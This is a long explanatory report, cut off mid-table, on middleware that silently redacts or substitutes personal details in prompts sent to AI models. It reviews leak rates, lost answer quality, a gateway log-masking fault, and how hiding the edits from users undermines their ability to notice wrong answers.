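# Silent redaction of AI inputs: effects on answers, privacy and user oversight

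## What silent redaction is and how it works

Silent redaction is the removal or replacement of part of a prompt or answer without telling the user. A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to an AI model. Most people use models that run on another company's servers, and their prompts can pass through middleware on the way there. Middleware is software that sits between the user and the model and can read and change both prompts and answers. Some middleware runs on the user's own device. An organisation can also send all of its model traffic through a single gateway and set the rules there for every employee and application.

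Middleware mostly looks for information that identifies people. Direct identifiers, such as a full name or an email address, point to one person by themselves, while indirect identifiers do so only in combination with others. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a tool that warns its user when a US postcode, a birth date and a gender appear in the same message, although each alone fits many people. Indirect identifiers can also be ordinary descriptions. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The CFO whose wife works at the competitor", which names nobody but may fit only one person.

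### Why organisations edit prompts

According to Agyemang and colleagues, the company that runs a model may log a prompt it receives, keep it, train on it, or have to hand it over under a subpoena. How likely each is depends on the contract. In its developer documentation as of November 2026, OpenAI commits not to train on data sent through its API (the interface other software uses to reach its models) unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Free services can protect prompts less. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* as of April 2025, the company used content from unpaid accounts to improve its products, human reviewers could read that content, and users were not to submit any personal information.

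LiteLLM, which makes a widely documented gateway, recommends masking to help comply with the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), the US health privacy law (HIPAA) and California's consumer privacy act.

An organisation can also ask the provider not to keep its data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company does not retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. But customers need approval for this, and they have to trust the provider to comply. Jathanna says that users have no technical means of checking whether providers follow their policies in general. Redaction appeals to organisations because they can do it themselves before sending anything to the provider.

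### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user types this into an assistant at work: "My sister Marta Figueiredo lives in Porto. How far is she from the hospital in Lyon where our mother is having surgery?" Existing products follow the steps below to process a prompt like this.

The middleware first finds the sensitive details, usually by combining two methods. Pattern matching searches for text with a fixed shape, such as an email address or a card number. Jathanna's tool treats a 16-digit number as a credit card only if it passes the checksum used for real card numbers. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to label stretches of text as people, places or organisations, partly from the words around them. Nothing in the question about Marta has a fixed shape, so pattern matching alone would let all of it through. Named-entity recognition picks out "Marta Figueiredo", "Porto"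 and "Lyon".

Deciding whether a place is private is harder. Jathanna's tool leaves "Wyoming" unchanged in a question about the state's tax benefits but replaces it in a sentence about someone who lives there. OpenAI built Privacy Filter, a small detection model released in April 2026, to make similar judgements from context. OpenAI warns that the model can miss unusual identifiers and can remove too much or too little from short texts. Anything a detector misses goes to the provider unaltered, and the share of sensitive items missed is called the leak rate.

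Next the middleware edits the text. If it will undo the edit later, it also saves each original next to its replacement, in a table that Protect AI's *Anonymize Scanner* calls a vault. Agyemang and colleagues hold this table only in memory and discard it after each request, because a copy on disk would be a worse leak than the one the tool prevents. If the program crashes during a request, the table is lost and the answer stays redacted.

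The model then receives the edited prompt and answers it. In the restoration step, the middleware searches the answer for its own replacements and puts the originals back. In LiteLLM's example, a user gives her name as Jane Doe. The model receives a label in place of the name and greets the label, and the user reads a greeting to Jane Doe.

Restoration can fail because a model may shorten a false name or rewrite a label, and an exact search then finds nothing to replace. Jathanna's tool falls back on searching for parts of the name and for near matches. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter tool, which leaves any label that the model has altered or invented unchanged. The gateway of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building applications on language models, does not apply restoration to error messages from the provider, so whoever sent the request sees raw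 labels. Users are thus most likely to discover the redaction when restoration fails or the provider returns an error.

### Four kinds of edit

Deletion removes the detail and puts nothing in its place. An untyped mask replaces every detail with the same mark, such as [REDACTED]. A numbered placeholder shows the detail's type and a number, and a value that recurs keeps the same label. A surrogate is a realistic but false value, such as another name or city.

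The field has no settled vocabulary. The "redact" setting in Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer*, an open-source component that LiteLLM's tutorial relies on, deletes the text. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026), redaction means replacing the text with a fixed marker. The paper illustrates the anonymization options with "London", which can become [REDACTED], [CITY], "Lo" followed by asterisks, or a numbered location label that keeps it distinct from Berlin.

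That number helps a reader tell people apart. OpenAI demonstrates Privacy Filter on an email from Maya Chen to someone called Jordan, and the masked version replaces both names with [PRIVATE_PERSON]. A reader can no longer tell from the labels whether the sender and recipient are different people. The masking also removes the launch date that the email was written to confirm.

The question about Marta comes out of the four edits as follows. The replies are what a competent model could be expected to give.

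| Edit | What the model receives | What it can reply | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "My sister lives in. How far is she from the hospital in where our mother is having surgery?" | A request for the two cities | The same request |
| Untyped mask | "My sister [REDACTED] lives in [REDACTED]. How far is she from the hospital in [REDACTED] …" | A request for the missing details | The same request |
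| Numbered placeholder | "My sister PERSON_1 lives in CITY_1. How far is she from the hospital in CITY_2 …" | "I can't work out how far CITY_1 is from CITY_2 without knowing which cities they are." | "I can't work out how far Porto is from Lyon without knowing which cities they are." |
| Surrogate | "My sister Emma Clarke lives in Leeds. How far is she from the hospital in Bristol …" | "Leeds is about 270 km from Bristol." | "Porto is about 270 km from Lyon." |

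In a straight line, Porto is about 1,200 km from Lyon.

Three of the four edits leave the model unable to work out the distance. Numbered placeholders still show that the two cities differ. If Marta had lived in Lyon, both places would have become CITY_1, and the model could have replied that she was already in the same city as the hospital. Only the surrogate version produces a figure, which is wrong by more than 900 km.

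Designers of surrogate tools know that replacing place names can make answers wrong. Serenari and Lee (2025), in *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services*, describe a user who asks for the population of Chicago when the software has changed the city to Los Angeles. They propose replacing a detail only where the replacement leaves the answer intact. In their example, the software changes Palo Alto to nearby San Jose in a question about the weather, the model replies that San Jose is sunny, and the user reads that Palo Alto is sunny. This works as long as the two cities have the same weather. Nearby substitutes can't give a precise distance for the question about Marta, and cities farther from the real ones would hide more but could make the error larger. Jathanna makes a similar compromise for requests such as finding a pharmacy near an address, where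 the tool changes the house number by two to eight and keeps the street.

### The cost of the edit and the cost of hiding it

The user who reads "270 km" has been harmed in two ways. The edit made the answer wrong, which is a loss of task fidelity, meaning how closely the answer serves the user's actual request. The user was also not told about the edit and so lost the means to notice, explain or correct the error, which is a loss of oversight.

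Telling the user about a redaction removes most of the harm done by hiding it, but doesn't correct the answer. In the example, suppose the assistant still uses the surrogate cities but adds one line under the answer: "This assistant replaced Porto and Lyon with other cities before sending your question." The figure is just as wrong as before, but the user now knows to disregard it and can open a map or ask permission to send the real cities.

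Some edits barely affect the answer. If the same user had asked for a get-well card signed by Marta, the model could have written one signed by Emma Clarke, and swapping the original name back in would have fixed it completely. Not telling the user about the edit still does some harm in such cases, though less, because the user cannot tell which requests the edits damage.

The restored answer does not reveal the substitution. Restoration looks up names in a table and swaps them. The number 270 and anything else the model worked out from Leeds and Bristol are not in the table, so they stay unchanged. With the false names gone, the sentence reads as if the model had considered Porto and Lyon and got the distance wrong. A user who knows the distance between the cities will probably draw that conclusion and may switch to another model. Switching will not help if both models are behind the same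 gateway.

Asking the model does not reveal the substitution either. Jathanna's tool keeps two copies of each conversation, one with the real values to show the user and one with only surrogates to send to the provider. If the user asks "Did you really use Porto and Lyon?", the model receives a question about Leeds and Bristol, finds those names earlier in the conversation, and answers yes. That answer is correct for the text the model received, but the user wrongly takes it to mean that the model used Porto and Lyon.

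In the placeholder version, the model's restored reply is a refusal to discuss Porto and Lyon without knowing which cities they are, which looks like a fault in the model. The restored text in LangChain's example for its gateway is more reassuring. An agent reports "Confirming John Smith's SSN to be 123-45-6789" and promises a refund. The model saw neither the name nor the social security number, so at most it could have checked that two placeholders matched.

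Designers treat this invisibility as a merit. One of Jathanna's three requirements is that the system be "transparent to the user", meaning that the user should notice nothing. Serenari and Lee count a response as "synthetic" if the user can perceive any disturbance in it. The aim is reasonable, since nobody wants a letter addressed to PERSON_1. But software could restore a name such as "Porto" and underline it to show that it had been removed, and the letter would be just as readable.

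### Hidden from whom

An edit can be hidden from the user, from the model, or from the operator, the organisation that runs the application or the gateway.

Users are the easiest people to leave unaware of redaction. LangChain's administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation without changing any application's code, so even an application's developers need not be involved. LiteLLM's administrators can open a log page that shows the original text beside the masked text, but the person who typed the prompt can't see this comparison by default. LiteLLM can also be set to block requests, which is more visible because the gateway returns an error naming the type of detail it found.

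Whether the model can detect the edit depends mostly on the kind of edit. Masks and placeholders are visible in the text, and some middleware also explains them. LangChain's gateway puts a notice at the top of the prompt so that the model will treat the placeholders as values it can reuse, and Protect AI offers a similar optional preamble. When the edit is visible to the model, the reply may reveal it to the user. One of LiteLLM's sample replies, for example, mentions placeholders for sensitive data. Surrogates tend to hide the edit from both the model and the user because the substituted text looks ordinary. In the Leeds example, the model therefore has no grounds to doubt the 270 km figure.

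Operators usually know what they have configured, and LangChain's request logs record that redaction took place and which types of detail it removed. But operators can still be wrong about what the provider received. If a scanner in LangChain's gateway fails, the request goes to the provider without that scanner's edits, and by default the same happens when scanning takes longer than two seconds. Langfuse's *PII masking patterns for LLM applications* explains that masking the stored record of a request does not change what the model provider receives, so an engineer who finds [REDACTED] in a log cannot infer that the model did not receive the name. If the provider alters a request on its own servers, the gateway's records will not show the change, and the operator will know no more about it than the user does.

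## A redacting gateway measured: leaks, lost content and worse answers

A gateway's logs can record what its detector found, but not what the detector missed. Counting the misses requires test prompts in which someone has already marked every sensitive item. Agyemang and colleagues built such a test for LLM-Redactor, a program that runs on a developer's own computer and edits each request before it goes to the model's provider.

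### How LLM-Redactor edits a prompt

LLM-Redactor has four options that work on ordinary computers, and a developer can switch each one on or off.

The gateway detects sensitive items with Presidio and a set of fixed patterns, replaces them with numbered placeholders, and later restores the originals. If the detector finds 95% of email addresses, the other 5% leak.

Rephrasing targets identifying descriptions that contain no name for a detector to find. A small model on the developer's computer rewrites the prompt, leaving out identifying details but keeping the technical question. If fewer than 70% of the key technical terms survive, the program discards the rewrite and sends the redacted version. It discarded 33 of 200 rewrites of prompts that identify people only by description. Agyemang and colleagues found that the model still occasionally invented details or cut technical context that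 the question needed.

Local routing keeps some prompts on the computer. A model with 3 billion parameters classifies each request as trivial or complex, and the program answers the trivial ones locally. Those requests leak nothing, but their answers come from a much weaker model than the provider's.

Noise replaces randomly chosen words with words of similar meaning. The idea comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much an output reveals about any one part of the input. A parameter, ε, sets the strength, and a lower ε means more noise. The program replaces each eligible word with probability

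p(ε) = 1/(1 + e^ε).

At the default setting, ε = 4, e^ε is about 54.6, so the probability is 1/55.6, or about 1.8%. A prompt with 200 eligible words would lose three or four of them on average. Sensitive words are no more likely to be drawn than others, so a surname that the detector missed still has about a 98% chance of reaching the provider.

The paper also covers protected hardware, split models and two kinds of encrypted computation. Agyemang and colleagues only partially demonstrated these, and did some of that by simulation, so the paper's useful measurements are of the four options above.

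### What reached the provider

The benchmark has 1,300 synthetic prompts with 4,014 annotations, each marking one sensitive item. All the prompts come from 64 templates. Agyemang and colleagues expect real prompts to be more varied and to expose more blind spots.

An item counts as an exact leak if it appears word for word in the outgoing prompt, and as a partial leak if only a fragment of at least four consecutive characters does. The combined leak rate adds the two. The table gives each rate as a share of the annotated items, and its last column gives the share of prompts that the program answered on the device.

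| Type of text | Redaction: exact | Redaction: combined | Redaction and rephrasing: combined | With local routing added: combined | Answered locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with personal details | 7.0% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 0.6% | 94% |
| Configuration files with passwords and keys | 16.2% | 31.8% | 31.6% | 6.4% | 75% |
| Prose that identifies people implicitly | 11.4% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 43.6% | 54% |
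| Proprietary code | 42.8% | 58.5% | 55.8% | 31.3% | 38% |

In prose with personal details, redaction caught every email address, phone number and social security number. It missed 6.0% of postal addresses, 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisation names, which are hardest to detect when they look like ordinary words. Employee numbers leaked 79.8% of the time until Agyemang and colleagues added a pattern for "EMP-" followed by digits, after which none leaked. A company that numbers its staff differently would need its own pattern.

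Code had the highest rate of exact leaks. Its sensitive items include internal function names, database structures and project codenames, which an outside detector has little way to tell from the rest of a program.

Rephrasing lowered the combined rates only slightly, and exact leaks rose from 16.2% to 21.4% in configuration files and from 11.4% to 16.4% in implicitly identifying prose. Agyemang and colleagues do not explain the increase. Rephrasing also raised the processing time for a typical request from under 30 milliseconds to between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds.

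Adding noise did not reliably reduce leaks. At ε = 4, the combined rate was lower than with redaction alone for code (51.7% against 58.5%) but higher for prose with personal details (17.6% against 15.3%). A test with stronger noise and a weaker detector that used only fixed patterns shows part of the reason. At ε = 2, where the program replaces about 12% of eligible words, exact leaks in prose with personal details fell from 60.0% to 49.3%, but the combined rate fell only from 81.2% to 80.1% because fragments of the changed items remained.

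The paper's headline figure is a 0.6% combined leak rate for personal details when local routing, redaction and rephrasing are used together. Most of the reduction in leaks comes from routing, which avoids sending many of the prompts. With routing alone, 6.3% of the sensitive items in this type of prose went to the provider. Adding redaction and rephrasing cut that to 0.6%, so about a tenth of the items in the prompts actually sent still leaked. That is not much better than the 13.9% that leaked with redaction and rephrasing but no routing. For code, the same calculation gives about 52%, compared with 55.8% without routing.

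The headline result depends on a small local model answering 472 of the 500 prompts. Agyemang and colleagues attribute that high share to the simple sentences in their templates. They did not test how good the local answers were.

### Why the same text scores both 11% and 95%

The two leak rates for redaction differ most for prose that identifies people implicitly. In one of the paper's examples, the sensitive item is the whole phrase "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor". If the detector recognises the company, the provider receives something like "the CFO of ORG_1 whose wife works at the competitor". This counts as a partial leak rather than an exact one, because nearly all of the phrase remains but it no longer appears word for word. Of the items, 11.4% leaked exactly and another 83.6% leaked partially, which gives the combined rate of 95.0%.

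Neither figure measures whether someone could identify the CFO. The exact rate is too lenient, since changing a single word reduces an item's score to zero. The combined rate is too harsh, since four letters of a common word count as a leak even if nothing revealing remains. Agyemang and colleagues accept that the combined rate is unreliable for this type of text.

They therefore also gave 20 of these prompts to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and asked whether the text still identified the same person or organisation. The answer was yes for 95% of prompts after redaction, 100% after redaction and rephrasing, and 95% with no redaction. It should have been yes for every unredacted prompt, so the model's errors are as large as the differences between the options. The model was also given the original description, whereas an outsider would have to work out from the remaining text who the person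 was.

The result is still believable because the rewrites can keep identifying details. The rephrasing model described the CFO as "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor", and that relationship identifies the person. Agyemang and colleagues argue that removing the relationship would make such a prompt useless, because the prompt is about that relationship.

The choice of measure affects the paper's advice to practitioners. Its decision rule recommends redaction alone if an exact leak rate of up to 25% is tolerable. Prose that identifies someone implicitly is well within that limit at 11.4%, although redaction leaves most of the description in place. Elsewhere, the paper recommends using protected hardware for this kind of text or refusing to send it.

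### Whether the answers got worse

Agyemang and colleagues measured the effect on answers by having Qwen 3.5 4B, another small open model, respond to the original and the redacted version of each prompt. A judge model chose the response that better addressed the user's question. If redaction made no difference, the judge should have favored the response to each version about half the time.

Qwen itself was the first judge. It preferred the response to the unredacted prompt in 78% of 50 cases with personal details and in 80% of 50 cases with passwords and keys. Because a model may favour text from its own model family, Llama 3.2 3B also judged 20 of the cases with personal details. It preferred the response to the unredacted prompt in 75% of them.

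These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 87% for the 78% result, and about 53% to 89% for Llama's. Both intervals are above 50%, so redaction probably did make this model's responses worse, according to the judges.

It is unclear how much worse the responses were. Agyemang and colleagues call the loss "modest", but a preference rate does not measure how much worse a response is. A response that leaves out a customer's name and one that gets a calculation wrong each count as one lost comparison. The judges also had no correct answers to compare the responses with, and models of their size, 3 or 4 billion parameters, can overlook errors. A stronger answering model might handle placeholders better, or it might lose more because it would have made better use of the missing details.

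Agyemang and colleagues do not say whether the program restored the original details before the judge read the responses. If it did not, some of the preference may be due to placeholders that a user would never see.

### The cost of a more thorough rewrite

LLM-Redactor's rephrasing left most implicit descriptions recognisable, so its results cannot show how much content a more thorough rewrite would lose. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured that loss in *RedacBench* by counting the facts that remain after redaction.

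The benchmark contains 514 human-written texts: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 36 student essays. It also has 187 security policies, which define what counts as sensitive. Some are narrow, such as one covering instructors' names, and others cover all of an organisation's strategic information. A language model and two human annotators broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, each a small fact that a reader can infer. One email asks for help with financing a 134-unit apartment complex in San Marcos, and its propositions include the location, the number of units and the month in which the land purchase should close.

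A redaction system receives a text and a policy and returns an edited text. GPT-4.1-mini then checks which propositions a reader could still infer. The benchmark produces two scores:

- Security is the number of sensitive propositions removed, divided by all sensitive propositions.
- Utility is the number of non-sensitive propositions preserved, divided by all non-sensitive propositions.

Suppose an email contains ten propositions and a policy classifies four of them as sensitive. A system that removes three of those four but loses two of the other six scores 75% for security and 67% for utility.

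Jeon and colleagues compared masking, which deletes words and phrases that match the policy, with having a model rewrite the whole text. They also fed the rewritten text back to the model for another round. The highest security score came from GPT-5 mini after two rounds.

| Method, using GPT-5 mini | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| One round of rewriting | 63.4% | 57.2% |
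| Two rounds of rewriting | 80.9% | 37.6% |

Two rounds of rewriting removed almost twice as much sensitive information as masking, but kept only half as much of the other content. Masking had similar limits with all eleven models tested, with security scores from 36% to 52%. A reader can often still infer a fact from the surrounding sentences after its keywords are deleted.

A system that deleted propositions at random would, on average, get security and utility scores that add up to 100. GPT-5 mini's scores add up to about 118 with masking, 121 after one rewrite and 119 after two. By this measure, the extra rewriting made the model remove more without making it much better at telling sensitive facts from harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat better, with 59.5% security and 68.6% utility after one rewrite, a total of about 128. All eleven models date from 2025, and newer ones may distinguish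 the two kinds of facts more reliably.

The utility score measures the text that a model would receive rather than the answer it would give, although a model cannot use a fact that is missing from its prompt. The score also counts every proposition equally, even though a fact's importance depends on the task. Without the closing date, a model could still check the tone of the San Marcos email, but it might not be able to plan the purchase.

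Rewriting can also hide lost or changed facts. With GPT-4.1, rewritten texts scored higher than masked ones for readability (94.8 against 89.1) but preserved far fewer of the non-sensitive facts (55.1% against 82.0%). Jeon and colleagues extracted 4,460 propositions from the rewritten texts and found that 150 had no support in the originals. In their example, the name Patti became Alice. As with a surrogate, nothing in the fluent text shows the model that a fact was changed.

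Conversations are harder to redact than finished documents. When Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano each text in pieces, as in a chat, security fell from 64.1% to 55.2% while utility rose from 52.6% to 60.9%. The model let through details that only later passages made sensitive. A gateway handling a live conversation has the same problem, because it cannot take back what it has already sent.

### A log-masking setting that changed the answers

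Operators who want to avoid these losses can leave the live conversation unchanged and mask only the stored logs. The provider then receives everything, but fewer people inside the organisation can read personal details later. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* documents a "logging_only" mode, which applies masking before logging and "Not on the actual llm api request / response".

In *Mask PII at the gateway*, Fernandes followed the documented configuration in August 2026 and got a different result. Fernandes asked a model which US city uses the area code 415, expecting "San Francisco", but saw only a LOCATION label. The model had received the number and identified the city, but the gateway masked the answer before it reached the user.

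LiteLLM's documentation supports most of Fernandes's explanation. A separate setting controls whether the gateway scans prompts, answers or both, and the default is both. The documentation describes scanning an answer as a way to mask it "before it reaches the user". Neither the documentation's example configuration for log masking nor the one in LiteLLM's tutorial changes that default. An operator who copies either example therefore combines a mode that is supposed to leave answers alone with a default that masks them.

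The documentation does not specify which instruction takes precedence. Fernandes's test and reading of the source code indicate that the scan of answers runs on the live response whatever mode the operator has chosen. But Fernandes's printout of the loaded settings, which appears before the fix, already gives the scope as prompts only, so either Fernandes captured it later or the gateway reported a setting that it was not applying.

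Adding one line to restrict the scan to prompts fixed the problem. The model then answered "San Francisco" and also named the right state for four other area codes, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

Someone had already reported the fault to LiteLLM in June 2026. The project closed the report a day later with a change that, according to Fernandes, dealt with masking prompts instead of answers. Fernandes tested version 1.96.2. LiteLLM's later release notes, *v1.100.0*, list only one change to Presidio masking, which concerns very long texts. LiteLLM's documentation now covers that change but still gives the log-masking example without the extra line.

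Even the corrected setting left personal data in the logs. In *Clean traces, untouched answers*, Fernandes asked about a customer called Maria Alvarez and found her name masked in the stored prompt but readable in the stored reply, because the model had repeated it. Extending the scan to replies fully masked the log but also masked the user's answer. Fernandes eventually wrote a separate component that masks a copy of the reply after the user has received the original.

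A user who sees a label in place of a name cannot easily tell whether the gateway masked the prompt, so that the model never received the name, or masked only the reply. Fernandes tested which had happened by asking for just the first letter of Maria's name. The reply was "M", which the detector had no reason to mask, so the model must have received the real name.

Other faults in LiteLLM exposed information that operators would expect it to protect. The *v1.100.0* notes record a fix for a fault that sent some requests to the model with personal data unmasked when operators used one third-party detection service. LiteLLM's *v1.90.4* restored scanning of text sent through the Responses API, an interface applications use to reach models. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how logging detection results could copy API keys and other credentials into logs and monitoring systems, but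 only when a custom detector returned the whole request along with its result.

### Passing doubtful text through or refusing it

Even a correctly configured gateway needs a rule for items detected with low confidence. Presidio gives each item it finds a confidence score. In Fernandes's tests, an email address scored 1.0, a first name 0.85 and a US phone number with its area code 0.4. Presidio did not detect 555-0142, which had no area code.

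LiteLLM lets operators set a minimum score and ignores every detection below it. One of its sample configurations sets a general minimum of 0.7. An operator who copied it and added phone numbers to the list of items to mask would let through, unmasked, a phone number that scored 0.4, and the user would have no sign of the detection.

Broadening what the detector matches also makes it mask text it should leave alone. Fernandes added a pattern for any three digits followed by a hyphen and four more. In a small test, it masked all 12 phone numbers but also all 12 lookalikes, which included order, invoice and part numbers. A longer pattern that required a cue such as "call" or "mobile" before the digits masked the same 12 phone numbers and none of the lookalikes. Fernandes warns that it will miss phone numbers introduced in ways the pattern doesn't list. In a sample log in LiteLLM's documentation,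 the gateway makes a similar mistake, labelling a postcode as a US driving licence.

LLM-Redactor has a strict mode that refuses to send a request if the detector finds something but gives it a score below 0.5. A phone number with a score of 0.4 would stop the request, whereas a LiteLLM gateway with a minimum of 0.5 would send the number unmasked. LiteLLM can block requests too, but its sample configuration for blocking credit card numbers counts only detections that score at least 0.8, so a less certain match goes to the provider.

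A refusal leaves the user without an answer, at least until they reword the request, but the user learns that something in the prompt caused a problem. Agyemang and colleagues don't report how often strict mode refuses harmless requests, and refusals could become tiresome with a detector that often gives low scores. Strict mode also can't stop anything the detector misses, so an undetected phone number, such as a bare 555-0142, goes to the provider in either mode.

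## What removing or replacing details does to the answer

Agyemang and colleagues found that redaction probably made replies worse, but they edited every detected detail at once, so their results cannot show which details the model needed. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) edited one detail at a time and scored the reply after each edit.

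### One detail at a time

The experiment used 384 prompts, each with exactly five sensitive statements, which are short pieces of text that reveal something about the user, such as an occupation or an illness. The prompts came from a larger collection. About three-fifths of that collection was real conversations with chatbots, and the rest was impersonal prompts to which a language model had added invented personal backgrounds.

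Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the prompts into six types by what the user wanted and the statements into seven types of information. It then rewrote each prompt without one of its statements and answered both versions. A reward model, which estimates how good a reply would look to people, scored the two replies. The effect of the edit is the difference between the scores:

ΔR = R(edited) − R(original)

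Suppose the reply to the original prompt scores 20, and the reply to the same prompt without the user's occupation scores 14. Then ΔR is −6. The scores have no natural unit, so a ΔR of −6 is worse than −2 but does not mean the reply is 6% worse.

The answering model had no sign of the edit. The removal instructions required a sentence that still read naturally, with no mark where the detail had been.

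| Detail removed | What the user wanted | ΔR |
|---|---|---|
| Social and family details | A task carried out | −14.25 |
| Health | Personal conversation or support | −5.78 |
| Social and family details | Personal conversation or support | −2.07 |
| Health | Analysis or reasoning | +0.12 |
| Health | A task carried out | +0.19 |
| Finances | Factual information | +0.56 |

The largest loss in the table comes from removing constraints. If someone asks for a seating plan and mentions that two cousins are not on speaking terms, a model that never sees this may seat them side by side in a plan that looks complete. Removing details from a personal conversation causes a different kind of loss, because a model can't be sympathetic about an illness it doesn't know about.

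Liu and colleagues attribute the small gains at the bottom of the table to the removal of distractions. They may be right, but they report no confidence intervals, and gains this small could be due to chance. Health details make up about 3% of the statements in the full collection, and tasks to carry out make up about 18% of the prompts. If the 384 prompts have a similar mix, the +0.19 is an average over roughly ten statements. The safer conclusion is that removing these details did no measurable harm, which is still useful for designing a redaction tool.

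### When a false detail is worse than none

Liu and colleagues then repeated the edits with surrogates. The instructions asked for realistic substitutes and ruled out obvious placeholders such as [NAME]. To compare the two methods they calculated a strategic differential:

D = ΔR(remove) − ΔR(replace)

If removing a detail lowers the answer's score by 6 points and replacing it with a surrogate lowers it by 9, D is −6 − (−9) = +3, and removal is the better choice. When D is negative, the surrogate is better.

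The highest value, +14.04, was for health details in tasks to carry out. Removal scored +0.19 there, so replacement must have scored about −13.85. Liu and colleagues attribute this to false premises, where the model does the task for someone with a different illness. Suppose a user with coeliac disease asks for a weekly shopping list. If the software removes the illness, the list is generic, and the user may notice the bread and wonder why it is there. If the software changes the illness to high blood pressure, the list is low in salt but still contains bread, and it looks as if the model has taken the user's health into account. The wrong distance between Porto and Lyon came about in the same way.

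This result is odd, because if health details matter so little to these tasks that removing them does no harm, the model should also be able to ignore false ones. Part of the penalty may come from replies that only mention the wrong illness. Liu and colleagues describe no restoration step in this experiment, and a tool that put the original details back would repair some of those replies. They also do not specify whether the reward model was given the original prompt or the edited one. With so few cases, a couple of very bad replies could account for much of the average. A false detail can clearly do more damage than a missing one, but 14 points is a poor guide to how much more.

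Surrogates did slightly better than removal in personal conversations that involved health (D = −1.64), where a reply about the wrong illness can still have the right sympathetic tone. They also did slightly better for financial details in problem solving (D = −1.33), where a made-up sum lets the model demonstrate a calculation. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because the method is right even though the figures are wrong. But it is a success only for users who know the sum is made up and can redo the calculation with the real one.

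### Details that depend on each other

Removing two details can cost more or less than the two separate losses suggest. Liu and colleagues measured this with an interaction score:

I(A,B) = ΔR(A,B) − [ΔR(A) + ΔR(B)]

Suppose removing the mention of a user's knee injury lowers the answer's score by 2 points, removing the mention of their love of running lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 9. Then I, the combined effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is −9 − (−5) = −4.

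Health details paired with interests and beliefs had an average score of −6.05. Liu and colleagues call this synergy and attribute it to a broken link between facts, since a health condition explains a change of lifestyle and the model cannot work out what the user wants without both. Social details paired with habits and activities scored +4.14. They attribute this to overlap, because a model that knows someone is a student can infer that the person studies.

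The formula suggests that these explanations should be swapped. When two details overlap, removing either one has little effect because the other supplies much of the same information, but removing both does more damage, so the score is negative. When two details are useful only together, removing either one causes the full drop. If each removal alone lowers the result by 6 points and removing both also lowers it by 6, I is −6 − (−12) = +6. The −6.05 is therefore what one would expect if health and interests partly substitute for each other. This matters for privacy because if only one of two overlapping details is removed, the other can still reveal the same information. Liu and colleagues sensibly advise removing overlapping details together, but a positive score does not identify them.

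Two of the scores are too large to take at face value. For tasks to carry out, social details paired with interests scored +47.8. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that removing unrelated noise helps the model focus, but social details were not noise in these tasks, since removing them alone lowered the replies' scores by an average of 14.25 points. A score of +47.8 means either that removing both details improved the replies enormously, or that the separate removals lowered scores by dozens of points and removing both avoided most of that loss. A few replies with extreme scores seem a more likely cause than a general effect. The +28.2 for health paired with professional background in personal conversations is doubtful for the same reason.

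The experiment also depends on one model from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the sorting, editing and answering. A newer model might ask for a missing detail where Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed. A reward model scores replies on how good they look, so a fluent reply that is wrong can score highly.

### Answers checked against a key

Deußer and colleagues avoided that last problem by using tests with reference answers. They gave five models questions from eleven benchmarks, with and without numbered placeholders in place of details, and restored the original details before marking. Average scores fell by 6.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two strongest models, and by 2.3 points for the weakest model.

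The effect varied widely between tasks. Scores for school science and common-sense questions mostly fell by less than 5 points, but every model lost between 22 and 48 points on RGB, a benchmark that asks questions about supplied documents. MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, has nearly as many edited details per prompt as RGB, yet scores there barely changed, so the number of edits does not explain the difference. A model can often solve a MuSR problem without the people's identities, as long as it can tell them apart. GPT-4o mini scored 70% on MuSR with numbered placeholders and only 52% when the same mark replaced every detail.

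Some of the failures show what is lost when placeholders replace details. One question asked what happens in a solar eclipse, but the software had replaced the Earth and the Sun with location labels. The model could no longer connect the answer options to facts about astronomy, and it chose the wrong one. In another question, the euro had risen from $1.36 to $1.40, but the software had replaced both amounts with labels, so it was impossible to tell whether the euro had gone up or down. The model wrote that it had gone down and chose an answer on that basis.

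Editing sometimes improved the answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, four of the five models gained between 1 and 8 points, and GPT-4o mini lost a point. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names can trigger false associations that a model has memorised. The TruthfulQA results are better evidence that editing removes distractions than the small gains in reward scores are, though the marking was imperfect. In one medical example, the software had replaced three of the four answer options with labels. The model leaned towards A, the only readable option, and received full marks although the printed key gives C.

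*Redakto* (2026), which describes another redaction tool, reports no substantial loss of usefulness in most cases. This is compatible with the other results, because most requests can be answered well without most personal details, and the serious losses occur when the answer depends on those details.

### A redactor that considers what the user wants

If the harm depends on the request, a tool could read the request before deciding what to edit. To build one, Liu and colleagues turned their findings into written guidelines, had a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, apply them to example prompts, and trained a much smaller model to imitate its decisions. The smaller model, Veilmind-4B, can run locally. It lists the sensitive statements in a prompt, decides whether to keep, remove or replace each one, and sends the edited prompt to the remote model. It then rewrites the remote model's reply using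 the original details.

The tool has one mode that favours useful replies and another that favours privacy. Liu and colleagues used 200 prompts to compare it with two earlier research tools, PUFT and Papillon. PUFT tries to keep only the details a task needs. Papillon uses a local model to write a new query for a remote model.

| Tool | Replies judged at least as good as without editing | Sensitive statements still in the prompt |
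|---|---|---|
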